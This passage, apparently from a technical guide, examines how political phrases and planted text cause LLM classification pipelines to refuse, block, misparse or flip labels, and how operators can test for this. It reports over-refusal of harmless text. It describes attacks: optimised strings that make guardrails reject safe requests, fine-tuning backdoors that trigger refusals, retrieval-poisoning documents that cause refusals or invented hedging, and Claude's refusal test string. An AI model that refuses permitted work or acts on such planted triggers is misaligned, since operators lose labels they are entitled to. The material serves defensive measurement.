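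Inserted phrases changed up to 66.7% of the labels for Cameroon and up to 34.2% for Nigeria in a single comparison, but the typical effect was smaller. Some phrases changed labels for one country but not for the other. A careful reader might take a phrase that delegitimises an armed group as information about what the group did, so these results are an upper bound on how much an irrelevant political phrase would affect these models.

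Four general-purpose models with 3 to 7 billion parameters classified 62% to 70% of the Cameroon events correctly and 65% to 79% of the Nigerian ones. Muki and Owolabi had further trained two other models on 81,104 African events. Those two classified 94% to 97% correctly, and the phrases hardly ever changed their labels. One of them was a retrained copy of Llama, so its robustness probably came from the extra training rather than a different design. These results fit the idea that a stray phrase has the most influence when a model's confidence in its label is low.

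Although the retrained models were robust to changes in phrasing, in Nigeria they still labelled state violence as legitimate more often than similar violence by other groups. Muki and Owolabi also found that when a label flipped, the general-purpose models often gave a reason that had little to do with the actual cause. Asking a model to justify its label is therefore a poor way to detect a flip.

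### Names in a news checker

*One Politically-Salient Entity Broke My Guardrail Pipeline* (martinsu, 2025), an operator's account from December, covers both parse failures and changed judgements. In the pipeline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a daily news summary, and a second instance of the model checked how recent, well written and plausible it was. The checker had to reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. It began rejecting summaries for reasons that seemed random. For example, it would request a change and then request that the change be reversed. The developer noticed that this happened when the text mentioned Donald Trump.

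To test this, martinsu gave the checker borderline news texts that were identical except for the name of one politician, apparently presented as the US president. All the texts passed with a generic name, 51.3% passed with Trump's name, and only 7.3% passed with the name of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. The reported statistics imply 150 runs of each version, so these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

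A later test checked whether a name could affect the judgement of unrelated material. Each input combined three questionable non-political items with one political item, which named either the politician or someone neutral. A system prompt stated that the politician was president. The table gives the results, with *p*-values from Fisher's exact test for the parse failures. A *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

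| Language and name | Pass rate with the name | Pass rate, neutral | Parse failures with the name | Parse failures, neutral | *p*-value for parse failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Trump | 84.0% | 84.0% | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.12 |
| English, Sanders | 94.0% | 90.0% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Latvian, Trump | 53.6% | 66.8% | 39 of 250 | 31 of 250 | 0.37 |
| Latvian, Sanders | 63.6% | 78.8% | 23 of 250 | 11 of 250 | 0.049 |
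| Finnish, Trump | 49.2% | 60.8% | 15 of 250 | 10 of 250 | 0.41 |
| Finnish, Sanders | 48.4% | 68.8% | 15 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 0.002 |

Only the differences for Sanders in Latvian and Finnish are significant, and the Latvian one only barely. Making six comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so a stricter significance threshold of about 0.008 makes more sense, and only the Finnish result meets it. Trump's name coincided with more parse failures in all three languages, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

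The pass rates fell in all four Latvian and Finnish tests, with *p*-values from 0.012 to less than 0.00001. Unreadable replies may explain part of the decline. With Sanders's name, the Finnish checker passed 51 fewer bundles and produced 13 more unreadable replies. If the developer counted unreadable replies as rejections, the 13 extra ones account for about a quarter of that drop.

The English bundles showed no detectable effect, but each version had only 50 runs, compared with 250 in the other languages. For Trump, the result is compatible with a true change of up to 14 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a drop as large as the one in Latvian or Finnish. For Sanders, however, a drop of 15 or 20 points is unlikely. In an earlier English test of unrelated content, pass rates were 8 or 9 points lower with either politician's name, though neither difference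 was significant.

Another weakness of the Latvian results is that the neutral bundles passed 66.8% of the time in the Trump test but 78.8% in the Sanders test. The system prompts presumably differed, because they named different presidents, but this 12-point gap is almost as large as the apparent effect of Trump's name. The totals also don't establish that the name affected the other items in a bundle. If one bad item was enough to fail a bundle, the checker may have rejected only the political one.

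All of this comes from one developer's tests of one model, which Google has since replaced. The developer published the code and raw results, so others can repeat the tests on newer models.

### Sensitive or merely implausible?

Sanders has never been president, so a checker that judges plausibility could reasonably reject a text that calls him president. The experiment introduces a politically sensitive name and a false claim at the same time, and either could trigger the rejection.

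Several results suggest that the checker rejected texts because they seemed implausible. Trump was president when martinsu ran the tests, and his name caused far fewer rejections than Sanders's. Some of the rejections for Trump might have occurred because most of the training text predated his return to office. With a system prompt stating that the named politician was president, the pass rate for the borderline English texts rose to 86.4% for Trump and 90.9% for Sanders. The pass rate for the generic name, which now contradicted the prompt, fell from 100% to zero. If the names themselves had caused the rejections, the prompt should not have changed the results so completely.

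But implausibility alone doesn't explain why the generic name passed every time without that prompt, since an invented president is just as false as President Sanders. The developer suggests that an obviously fictional name makes the model treat the text as a made-up scenario, whereas a real politician in the wrong job conflicts with what it has learned, and advises in *How POTUS Completely Broke My Flash 2.5-Based Guardrail* against clashing with the model's "worldview". The explanation is plausible, but both real people in the tests were politicians, so the tests can't separate the effect of fame from that of politics. A better experiment would also call Sanders a senator, which is true, and call a famous singer president, which is false but not especially political.

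Elbouanani and colleagues anticipated this problem and excluded sentences that a new name would make false, such as one that referred to "US President Donald Trump". But they kept one about someone recommending closer ties between Mussolini and Hitler, which becomes absurd when a living politician's name replaces Mussolini's. Still, their results depend much less on false claims than the news checker's do.

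The distinction matters for sentiment classification because the model doesn't need to decide whether a text is true. A review can be negative even if the customer is wrong about who is president. The large drops in pass rate may therefore not occur in a sentiment pipeline. Parse failures seem more likely to carry over, since both kinds of pipeline depend on the model following a format. If implausible claims do cause parse failures, news pipelines are especially vulnerable because they constantly process text about events that happened after the model's training. A surprising election result could then trigger a failure even if no government restricts discussion of it.

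### Political details in coding requests

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 added only details about the organisation that would use the code, so false claims are not an issue. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it generated code, and in most cases added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model tested attempted every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, producing 30,250 responses.

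Another language model scored the security of each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale, and the automated judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Code written for a political group can contain the group's name, which might have affected the automated judge's score. Few of the 85 responses are likely to have contained such a name, so the human check may not be enough for this experiment.

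The best-known result, that vulnerable code became more common when the prompt was about an industrial control system in Tibet, is based on few responses. With 50 tasks and five attempts at each, the 27.2% rate means 68 of 250 responses were vulnerable. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses, about 48 of those were vulnerable, and the difference has a *p*-value of about 0.04. Chance alone would produce about five differences that significant among 121 versions of the prompt.

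CrowdStrike's broader claim has more support, because the company reports significantly less secure code for several phrases that mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Judging by its published lists of phrases, each place or group probably appeared in 12 versions of the prompt, which produced about 3,000 responses. An average over all 12 would be a much better estimate than the single figure for an industrial control system.

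R1's 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong is harder to dismiss, because the Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning, sometimes with a remark that the group was sensitive, and then answered with a one-line apology. On the direct political questions in *R1dacted*, by contrast, R1 usually left its reasoning empty. The equivalent in a sentiment task would be for the model to correctly identify a complaint in its reasoning and then give an apology instead of the label.

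In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The app had a signup form but no authentication, so anyone could open all of it, including the admin panel. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had milder faults. The comparison is informal because the two prompts differed in more than the name of the group.

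CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the effect. It doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's views may have linked words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, which affected unrelated work. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow purpose makes a model behave badly on other tasks.

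If that explanation is right, classification could suffer in two ways. The negative association might push labels towards "negative", much as some politicians' names did in the sentiment experiment. Or the model might become less careful, which would add errors in both directions and could leave the average almost unchanged. Either effect would probably be small for clear reviews, where the model only has to choose one word and a detail like the kettle's broken lid points strongly to one answer. Sarcastic or mixed reviews would be more at risk. A program also leaves more room for error than a clear review, since any of its hundreds of lines can contain a security flaw.

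The position of the phrase also limits the comparison. CrowdStrike's system prompt presented the sensitive group as the client, so the model may have treated its work as help for that group. A customer who mentions Falun Gong in a review does not ask the model to help the movement, so the refusal rate should be well below 45%. But an operator could recreate CrowdStrike's conditions by accident. If a Tibetan human rights organisation named itself as the client at the start of its prompt template, every prompt would contain the sensitive phrase, even when the text to be classified had no political content.

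## Deliberate denial of service through inserted text

An organisation that names itself in its own template would disrupt its pipeline by accident, but an attacker might want to do so deliberately to keep certain texts from being labelled. How much damage the attacker can do depends on what they can change and what they know about the model.

### What an attacker can change

Anyone can write a review or a web page that a pipeline will later process. Altering the prompt template is harder, because the attacker has to break into the operator's software or get the operator to copy a doctored template. To poison the training data, the attacker has to slip bad examples into it, which an insider or a compromised training service could do.

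In an ordinary sentiment pipeline, strangers write the texts and the operator controls everything else, so the only attacker who fits this setup is someone who writes a review or web page. This attacker usually can't see the labels and therefore can't tell whether the text worked. He also may not know which model the operator uses.

The attacker also gains little if the pipeline sends each review separately. A review that causes a block or a refusal then deprives the operator of only one label, which the attacker could have done by not posting. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants people to read a post but monitoring software to miss it.

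An operator who puts several reviews into one prompt to save money is more exposed, because a phrase in one review can make the whole prompt fail. If each prompt holds 20 reviews and a random 1% of reviews contain such a phrase, about 18% of prompts will fail. The operator would then lose about 18% of the labels, compared with 1% if each review had its own prompt.

### Strings that make a guardrail reject safe requests

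In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) looked for short strings that would make a guardrail reject any harmless request they were added to. They tested the strings on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. With strings of English words averaging 30 characters, Llama Guard 3 wrongly classified 97.4% of the requests as unsafe.

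This attacker is much stronger than someone who writes a review. He can alter the template to add his string to every request. He also has the guardrail's weights and uses them to refine the string automatically. The researchers also tested a weaker attacker, who could only send requests and see the verdicts. The table shows the share of safe requests rejected when the strings could contain any characters.

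| Target | Attacker has the weights | String at the end | String at the start | String at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, first version | Yes | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

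Inserting the text at a random position probably comes closest to the case of a review, because a reviewer doesn't control the template text around his words. Even the weaker attacker has an advantage over a reviewer, because he can see the guardrail's verdicts, which a retailer's customers never see.

The attacker also needs to know the target model. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 caused its predecessor to reject 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o rejected only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to its reasoning. They didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4o is not a model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o also differs from Llama Guard in that it answers requests rather than only judging whether they are safe.

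Two results are more worrying for sentiment pipelines. Each new version of Llama Guard was more vulnerable to the attack than the last, which the researchers blame on developers paying too little attention to false alarms. The attack also worked better on short requests, and most reviews are short.

None of this shows how a guardrail would treat a political phrase. The researchers started from requests for harmful help, and some of the published strings still contain fragments of violent words. When they banned a list of toxic words, the strings became longer but were hardly less effective against Llama Guard 3. That model's unsafe categories include hate and elections, but none obviously covers a banned movement or a protest that a government wants forgotten, so a review that mentions one might well pass.

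### Poisoned training and the tested defences

Zhang and colleagues also retrained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on harmless questions paired with refusals. Ten such examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of safe requests. In another version, 20 examples trained the model to refuse when a request contained a particular sentence, an ordinary instruction unlikely to look suspicious to someone checking a template. GPT-3.5 then refused 77.8% of the requests that contained it. GPT-4o was far more resistant, refusing 2.3% and 12.5% in the same two tests.

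A political phrase could presumably serve as the trigger instead. The small Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained on 30 evasive answers about Taiwan comes close to this, although they tested it with questions about Taiwan, not reviews that mention it. If a downloaded model had such a trigger, a stranger could set it off by posting text that contains the phrase.

The researchers tried two existing defences against strings made with the guardrail's weights. One randomly alters the request before the guardrail checks it, and the other adds text optimised to counteract the attack. These lowered the attack's success rate to around 40%. But with the counteracting text or one form of random alteration, the guardrail caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones when no attack was under way. An operator with 100,000 ordinary reviews would therefore lose over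 10,000 labels to the defence, which is more than most attackers could remove.

Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary protection against break-ins and phishing, and checking the system manually when many requests fail. To show that templates can be vulnerable, they examined AnythingLLM, a program for building language model applications that lets users edit templates in local files. They counted 46 recorded vulnerabilities in it, most involving improper access to files. In their demonstration, an altered template made almost every request fail. But anyone who can rewrite a sentiment pipeline's template could also change the labelling instruction, which would do more damage and might take longer to notice.

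### From refusals to empty answers in retrieval systems

A retrieval system finds the documents in a collection that are closest to a user's question and gives them to a model, which uses them to answer. Because the model processes several documents together, a stranger's text can suppress what other people wrote. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding one document could make such a system refuse to answer a chosen question. One of their examples is a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

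The researchers assumed an attacker who could add and edit his own document but not change anyone else's. Depending on the model and the document collection, the attack stopped six small open-weight models from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before. Documents made for those models blocked at most 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents made specifically for GPT-4o blocked one question out of ten.

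The attacker had to know the exact wording of the question and send the system roughly 5,000 test queries for each document. A reviewer can't do that with a retailer's private pipeline.

The added documents were also easy to detect, with an average perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model) of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question reduced the attack's success rate to 16% or less. Shafran and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 7B, which one safety benchmark ranked as the most trustworthy of three models, was the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that a model trained to refuse readily would be easier to block by triggering a refusal.

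All of these models are now old, and a newer attack avoids some of the weaknesses. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that read like normal prose and made the model discuss the subject fluently without giving a definite answer, rather than refusing. They call this a *soft failure*. In their example, a system asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California" reports that sources conflict, although the conflict is invented. The attack exploits the caution that developers train into models for when evidence is uncertain.

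GPT-4.1 mini scored how useful each answer was. The researchers kept only questions whose answers scored at least 4 before the attack, and counted a soft failure when the score fell to between 2 and 3.5. Across three question sets and three small models, the attack caused soft failures on 80% to 98% of questions. Refusals and similarly useless replies never exceeded 15%.

GPT-4.1 mini's scores also guided the writing of the documents, so the attack may partly exploit that judge's preferences. The researchers checked the scores against human raters and other judge models, and report that the results held up. A bigger limitation is that the main tests used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which were already years old.

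The defences that had worked in 2024 mostly failed. A perplexity filter did little better than chance on general questions, and on financial ones the attack documents looked more natural than the real ones. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Giving the model ten documents instead of four didn't help, and software that looks for refusals found almost none.

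### False "neutral" labels

Both retrieval studies tested only question answering. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues think the same hedging could affect summaries, but left that to future work. The nearest equivalent in sentiment labelling is probably a false "neutral", since a model trained to avoid commitment can choose the middle label. Like other label flips, it would raise no error. The studies of Weibo and Bengali posts suggest that models already overuse such labels even without an attack.

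A soft failure should be harder to cause when the model labels one review at a time. In a retrieval system, the planted document casts doubt on a fact that other documents contain, but a review's sentiment is in the review itself, so inserted text can change the correct label. If a customer writes that the kettle is quick, the lid is fragile and opinions vary, the review is mixed, and "neutral" may be correct. The attack succeeds only if the model answers "neutral" when careful readers would still call the text negative. No one appears to have tested how often that can happen.

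The risk is greater if a retailer asks a model for customers' overall opinion of the kettle instead of labeling each review. A planted review claiming that people dispute the complaints could change the result for the whole product from "mostly negative" to "mixed". This would be a true soft failure, because one text would obscure the opinions in the others.

### The Claude test string

In one documented case, the provider supplied the trigger. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop Claude's reply while it is being sent. Anthropic calls these stops refusals but distinguishes them from refusals by the model itself, and they are closer to blocks. An older copy of the guide included a string that triggered one on demand, so that developers could test how their software handled it without writing anything harmful.

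Other people could use the string too. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where untrusted text might carry it into a prompt, including form fields, retrieved documents, the output of other software and chats with several users. Since the string worked only on Claude, a refusal also revealed which company's model an application was using.

The effect could last well beyond one message. Many applications resend the whole conversation with each new request, so the string stayed in the input and Claude kept refusing until someone removed the message or cleared the history. A sentiment pipeline that started a new conversation for each review would have lost one label. If it had kept 1,000 reviews in one conversation and the string appeared in the 300th, the remaining 700 would have failed as well.

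Operators could easily have missed these refusals. According to Anthropic, a reply stopped by a refusal still returns the success code 200, and a batch job lists it as "succeeded". Only a separate field shows that the reply ended in a refusal.

Frichette argues that the weakness was in applications that mixed untrusted text into their prompts, not in Claude. That seems generous to Anthropic, because the string worked on live systems even when developers weren't testing anything. Anthropic has since fixed the problem. Frichette reports that the string no longer worked as of May 2026, and the current guide doesn't include it.

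Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own work. Aphyr, a blogger annoyed by spam from language models, added it to every page of his site. When he asked Claude about a page, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. One reader wondered about doing the same with his code, and Aphyr thought it would probably work.

The string was an unreliable barrier, however. Aphyr found that it worked only with certain formatting, and another site owner had tried it without success. Claude also often used a stored copy of a page, so a newly added string could take days to have any effect. Another reader worried that the publicity would lead someone to write software that removes the string.

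Website owners who do this could distort sentiment analysis without intending to. A company measuring public opinion of AI from blogs would disproportionately lose posts by people who dislike AI enough to block it. The average would then be too favourable, even if all the remaining labels were correct.

### Political phrases as ready-made triggers

Anthropic could disable its string because only testers needed it. A provider that filters political keywords to comply with the law can't disable its filter as easily. Four of the five Chinese chat services in the traffic study blocked the same queries at input every time. On a service like that, a stranger might be able to trigger a block with an ordinary political phrase, without the model weights or the thousands of test queries that the other attacks required. Reviews sent through a developer interface could be handled differently.

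A political phrase is also harder to remove safely. Software could delete the meaningless test string and leave the customer's opinion intact, but a political phrase may be part of that opinion.

None of these cases involved a sentiment pipeline, but attackers have tried something similar on other software. The security company ESET reported in 2026 that hackers had put sensitive text in a malicious file in the hope that an AI scanner would refuse to inspect the rest, though it doesn't report whether this worked. ESET advises companies to treat missing output as a reason for further checks. If a sentiment pipeline silently drops failed texts, an attacker could use the same method to keep texts out of the results.

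## How to test a pipeline and estimate the effect of lost labels

An operator can use an insertion test to find out which phrases break a pipeline, and how often each one causes a lost label, before an attack or a banned anniversary exposes the problem. The test doesn't measure how far the missing labels distort the total, which depends on the opinions expressed in the lost posts.

### Preparing the texts

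The test should use real texts from the operator's own pipeline, since most published refusal rates come from prompts written for chatbots. A few hundred texts are enough to start with, and people should agree on the right label for each one before the test runs. The set should include some mildly worded texts as well as obvious ones, because an irrelevant phrase seems to have more influence when the model is unsure.

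Each text needs three versions: the original, one with the sensitive phrase and one with a control phrase. In the kettle review, the customer could mention buying the kettle on the anniversary of a suppressed protest in the sensitive version, and on the anniversary of a football final in the control version. The two phrases should match in tone and length, since some models refuse texts for being too long, as GPT-4.1 often did in the Wikipedia study by Dai and colleagues. Neither phrase should make a false claim, as the Gemini name swaps did by describing Bernie Sanders as president.

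One sensitive phrase and one control are too few, because an oddity in either could produce the whole difference between them. An operator can instead put a slot in each review and fill it with many different phrases. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) used this method in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, filling a slot in each of 800 prompts with the names of 41 groups of people to make 32,800 prompts. Their prompts asked for hateful text, so the refusal rates don't apply to sentiment labelling.

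The operator should use phrases on several political subjects and report the results for each subject separately. In Dai and colleagues' study, DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of all pages but 30.9% of those on subjects censored in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the pages on those subjects. An average over many subjects would make DeepSeek look safe for a pipeline that mostly handles Chinese news.

Position and language can also change the result. In the attacks on guardrails, strings were usually more effective at the end of a request than at a random position, so it makes sense to test the sensitive text at the beginning, middle and end of each review. The test should also cover every language the pipeline receives. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Taiwan in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian.

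Parse failures can also vary by language. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested models by asking them to take a position for or against parliamentary motions. Mistral 7B gave unusable replies to 14.92% of the Dutch motions, 0.78% of the Norwegian ones and none of the Spanish ones. The motions differed between countries, so language may not be the only cause. Most other models almost never gave an unusable reply, which suggests the problem depends heavily on the model.

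Everything else should match the working pipeline, including the template, host, model settings and parser. The operator should send the three versions in random order over the same few hours. If the control texts went out on Monday and the sensitive ones on Thursday, a change the provider made on Wednesday would look like an effect of the phrase.

### Counting the failures

The software can sort most results automatically. An error code or a content-filter marker indicates a block. A reply that is exactly one permitted label is valid, and the operator can compare it with the label for the original text. The remaining replies need a closer look to separate refusals from parse failures.

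Different kinds of missing labels are worth counting separately because they can affect different groups. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of 17,998 voters in North Carolina from their names. Haiku explicitly refused 21% of the names and answered "Unknown" for 29%. Among Black voters, those it answered "Unknown" for were older than average (55.0 years, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters), while those it explicitly refused to classify were younger. The two failures therefore bias the average age in opposite directions, which a single count of missing labels would hide.

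The control phrase matters most when counting label flips, because any added sentence can change a label. Suppose the sensitive phrase changes 30 of 500 labels and the control changes 25. Only the 5 extra changes could be an effect of politics. The operator should also record the direction of each change. If 15 labels become more positive and 15 become more negative, the average hardly changes even though 30 labels did.

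For blocks, refusals and parse failures, a simple calculation called McNemar's test shows whether the excess could be due to chance. Suppose an operator tests 500 pairs, each with a sensitive version and a control version of the same review. In 12 pairs only the sensitive version fails, and in 2 pairs only the control fails. The excess failure rate is

(12 − 2) / 500 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

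The other 486 pairs had the same result in both versions, so they contain no evidence about which phrase is worse. If the phrases were equally harmless, each of the 14 remaining pairs would be as likely to fail on one side as on the other, like 14 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013.

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get zero, one or two heads in 14 tosses. A result this uneven would be rare by chance, so the phrase probably causes failures. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

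Khorramrouz and Levy used the chi-square test, which in its ordinary form treats the two sets of replies as unrelated and so can lose much of the benefit of pairing. If another 20 reviews failed in both versions, the totals would be 32 failures with the sensitive phrase and 22 with the control. An ordinary chi-square test would then give a *p*-value of about 0.16, and the operator would probably conclude that the phrase was harmless.

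Testing many phrases raises the risk of false positives, as with CrowdStrike's 121 versions of a prompt. Five phrases in three positions and four languages make 60 comparisons, of which about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance. An operator can choose one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to test again on new texts.

### How many texts and runs

Even if a test produces no failures in 300 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a pipeline that receives 100,000 posts containing the phrase, a 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 missing labels.

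Repeated runs of the same review are not independent, so running 100 reviews three times each gives less information than running 300 reviews once each. In the court study by Wuhrmann and colleagues, chance explained only 27% of the variation in outcomes, and lasting differences between prompts explained the rest. If reviews behave similarly, three runs each of 100 reviews give about as much information as single runs of 122 reviews, and zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore add texts before adding repeats.

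Some repeats are still necessary because a single run can be very misleading. GPT-4.1 never refused the Wikipedia page "Anti-abortion movements" in Dai and colleagues' regular checks, but when they sent the page another 100 times, it refused 75 times. Five runs per version would be a reasonable start, although a text that fails one time in five has a 33% chance of passing all five.

McNemar's test uses one result for each version of a text, so an operator who runs each version several times must combine the results. The simplest rule is to count a version as failing if most of its runs fail. This rule does not count occasional failures, so the operator should also compare the versions' average failure rates.

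### Recognising a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to find refusals in free text. Software can search for phrases such as "I cannot", use a small classifier trained on examples of refusals, or ask a general-purpose language model to judge each reply. Researchers usually test these methods against human labels and report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

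κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when refusals are rare. If 1% of replies are refusals, a judge that never reports a refusal agrees with people 99% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

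Keyword searches miss polite or indirect refusals. In a check of 200 replies for *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of 94 refusals and had a kappa of 0.54. A trained judge reached a kappa of 0.80, close to the 0.81 between two people.

Keywords did better when Joad and colleagues tested them on replies to XSTest questions, with a kappa of 0.80. A trained classifier called WildGuard did better still, reaching 0.93. These figures exclude replies on which the human annotators disagreed. With those included, WildGuard's agreement with the human majority fell from 96.3% to 89.5%. The difficult replies were mostly partial answers, which people also find hard to classify.

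Language models make similarly good judges. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model judge matched the human verdict on 95 of 100 replies, with a kappa of 0.857. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three models matched the human majority on 45 of 50. In all five errors, the panel called an answer a refusal, and the three human annotators had split two to one. The panel's test left out empty replies, which a real pipeline would have to handle.

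Agreement between two models doesn't guarantee that either is right. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 to judge replies in English and several Indian languages, and GPT-6 Luna to check 7,200 of them. The two models agreed well in every language, with kappas of at least 0.86. Native speakers agreed closely with Gemma in most of the Indian languages, but in Telugu the kappa was only 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so one misunderstanding may have caused many of the errors. An operator should have a reader of each language check a sample of the judge's decisions.

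Disclaimers are also harder for judges to recognise than refusals. Wuhrmann and colleagues had three models judge every reply and took the majority verdict. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several judges, was about 0.98 for refusals but 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers.

These tests used samples with many refusals, and the same judge would do much worse where refusals are rare. The trained judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* caught 87 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 of the 106 other replies. With the same error rates, 10,000 replies containing 100 refusals would produce about 93 correct detections and more than 1,200 false alarms. Khorramrouz and Levy left fewer replies for the judge by first removing obvious refusals with a keyword list, which handled about 72% of the replies. The first step is even easier in a sentiment pipeline, because a reply that contains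 only the word "negative" can't be a refusal. A strict parser can accept such replies and send only the rest to the judge.

The judge should receive the reply without the review, which is usually enough because the task is always the same. Leaving out the review also hides which version is being judged and lowers the risk that the sensitive phrase will trigger the judge's own filter, as may have happened when Gemini blocked every attempt to judge moderated replies.

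### Repeating the test over time

A provider can change a model or a filter without telling its customers. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system, AI Watchman, to detect such changes. It sends the same Wikipedia pages to several models about every two weeks and publishes the share of pages on each subject that each model refuses.

The rise in GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned earlier was from 20% to 60% of the pages on Israel's global image. GPT-5's refusals of pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI announced neither change. Each subject had only about ten pages, so these increases amount to roughly four pages and two pages, respectively.

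Results like these could be chance, so Dai and colleagues ran a repeat test on GPT-4.1, which had also begun to refuse more pages on abortion. They sent it four pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it properly the other 12 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used as a control. The test shows that GPT-4.1 was refusing these abortion pages most of the time by then. It is weaker evidence that the model had changed, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times in the weeks before.

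Overall rates can also mislead if the runs cover different texts. DeepSeek's refusal rate in English stayed between 2.49% and 2.60% over five runs, then jumped to 4.66% on 29 August. But that run contained only 1,480 of the usual 3,774 entries and had 69 refusals, fewer than any of the full runs, so the jump may only reflect which entries it included. An operator should keep a fixed set of test texts and compare only those that completed in both runs.

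A new model can also break refusal detection. Dai and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and had to write an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. An operator who kept the old list might have counted fewer refusals only because the new model worded them differently.

AI Watchman costs about $10 per run for DeepSeek and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, because each run sends 18.8 million tokens and requires the model to return most of them. An insertion test is much smaller. If a short review and its template total 150 tokens, running three versions of 500 reviews five times uses about 1.1 million tokens, and each reply is only one word. An operator could therefore afford to repeat the test every month and after any change of model, host or template.

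### What standard benchmarks leave out

Developers often cite two public benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, as evidence that a model doesn't refuse too much. According to Wuhrmann and colleagues, XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to sound unsafe, and current models mostly pass it. OR-Bench contains more than 80,000 automatically generated prompts of the same kind, including a hard subset that current models still refuse.

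Both measure whether a model wrongly refuses a harmless question that sounds dangerous. A good score is some evidence that alarming words alone don't make a model refuse, which should help with a review that describes a product as "killer good". But the prompts are English questions addressed to the model, so they don't test whether it can label text that someone else wrote. They also focus on dangerous-sounding wording, and a date or a person's name can be politically sensitive without sounding dangerous.

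The two benchmarks also measure only outright refusals, so they miss the added warnings that can cause parse failures. Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that OR-Bench's hard subset consists of prompts that a particular group of models refused, so the results partly depend on how closely a new model resembles that group. For a sentiment pipeline, a good score on either benchmark is a reason to include a model in an insertion test, but not a substitute for the test.

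### What the missing labels do to the total

Suppose a company collects 10,000 posts about a new policy. Of these, 1,000 contain a sensitive phrase, and 80% of those are negative. Of the other 9,000, 30% are negative. The true number of negative posts is 800 + 2,700 = 3,500, or 35%.

Suppose the model refuses to label 900 of the 1,000 sensitive posts, regardless of their sentiment, and labels everything else correctly. It finds 80 negative posts among the remaining 100 sensitive ones and 2,700 among the non-sensitive ones. The result depends on how the software handles the refusals.

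| Treatment of the 900 refused posts | Negative posts | Posts counted | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals (the true result) | 3,500 | 10,000 | 35.0% |
| Drop them | 2,780 | 9,100 | 30.5% |
| Record them as neutral | 2,780 | 10,000 | 27.8% |
| Record them as negative | 3,680 | 10,000 | 36.8% |

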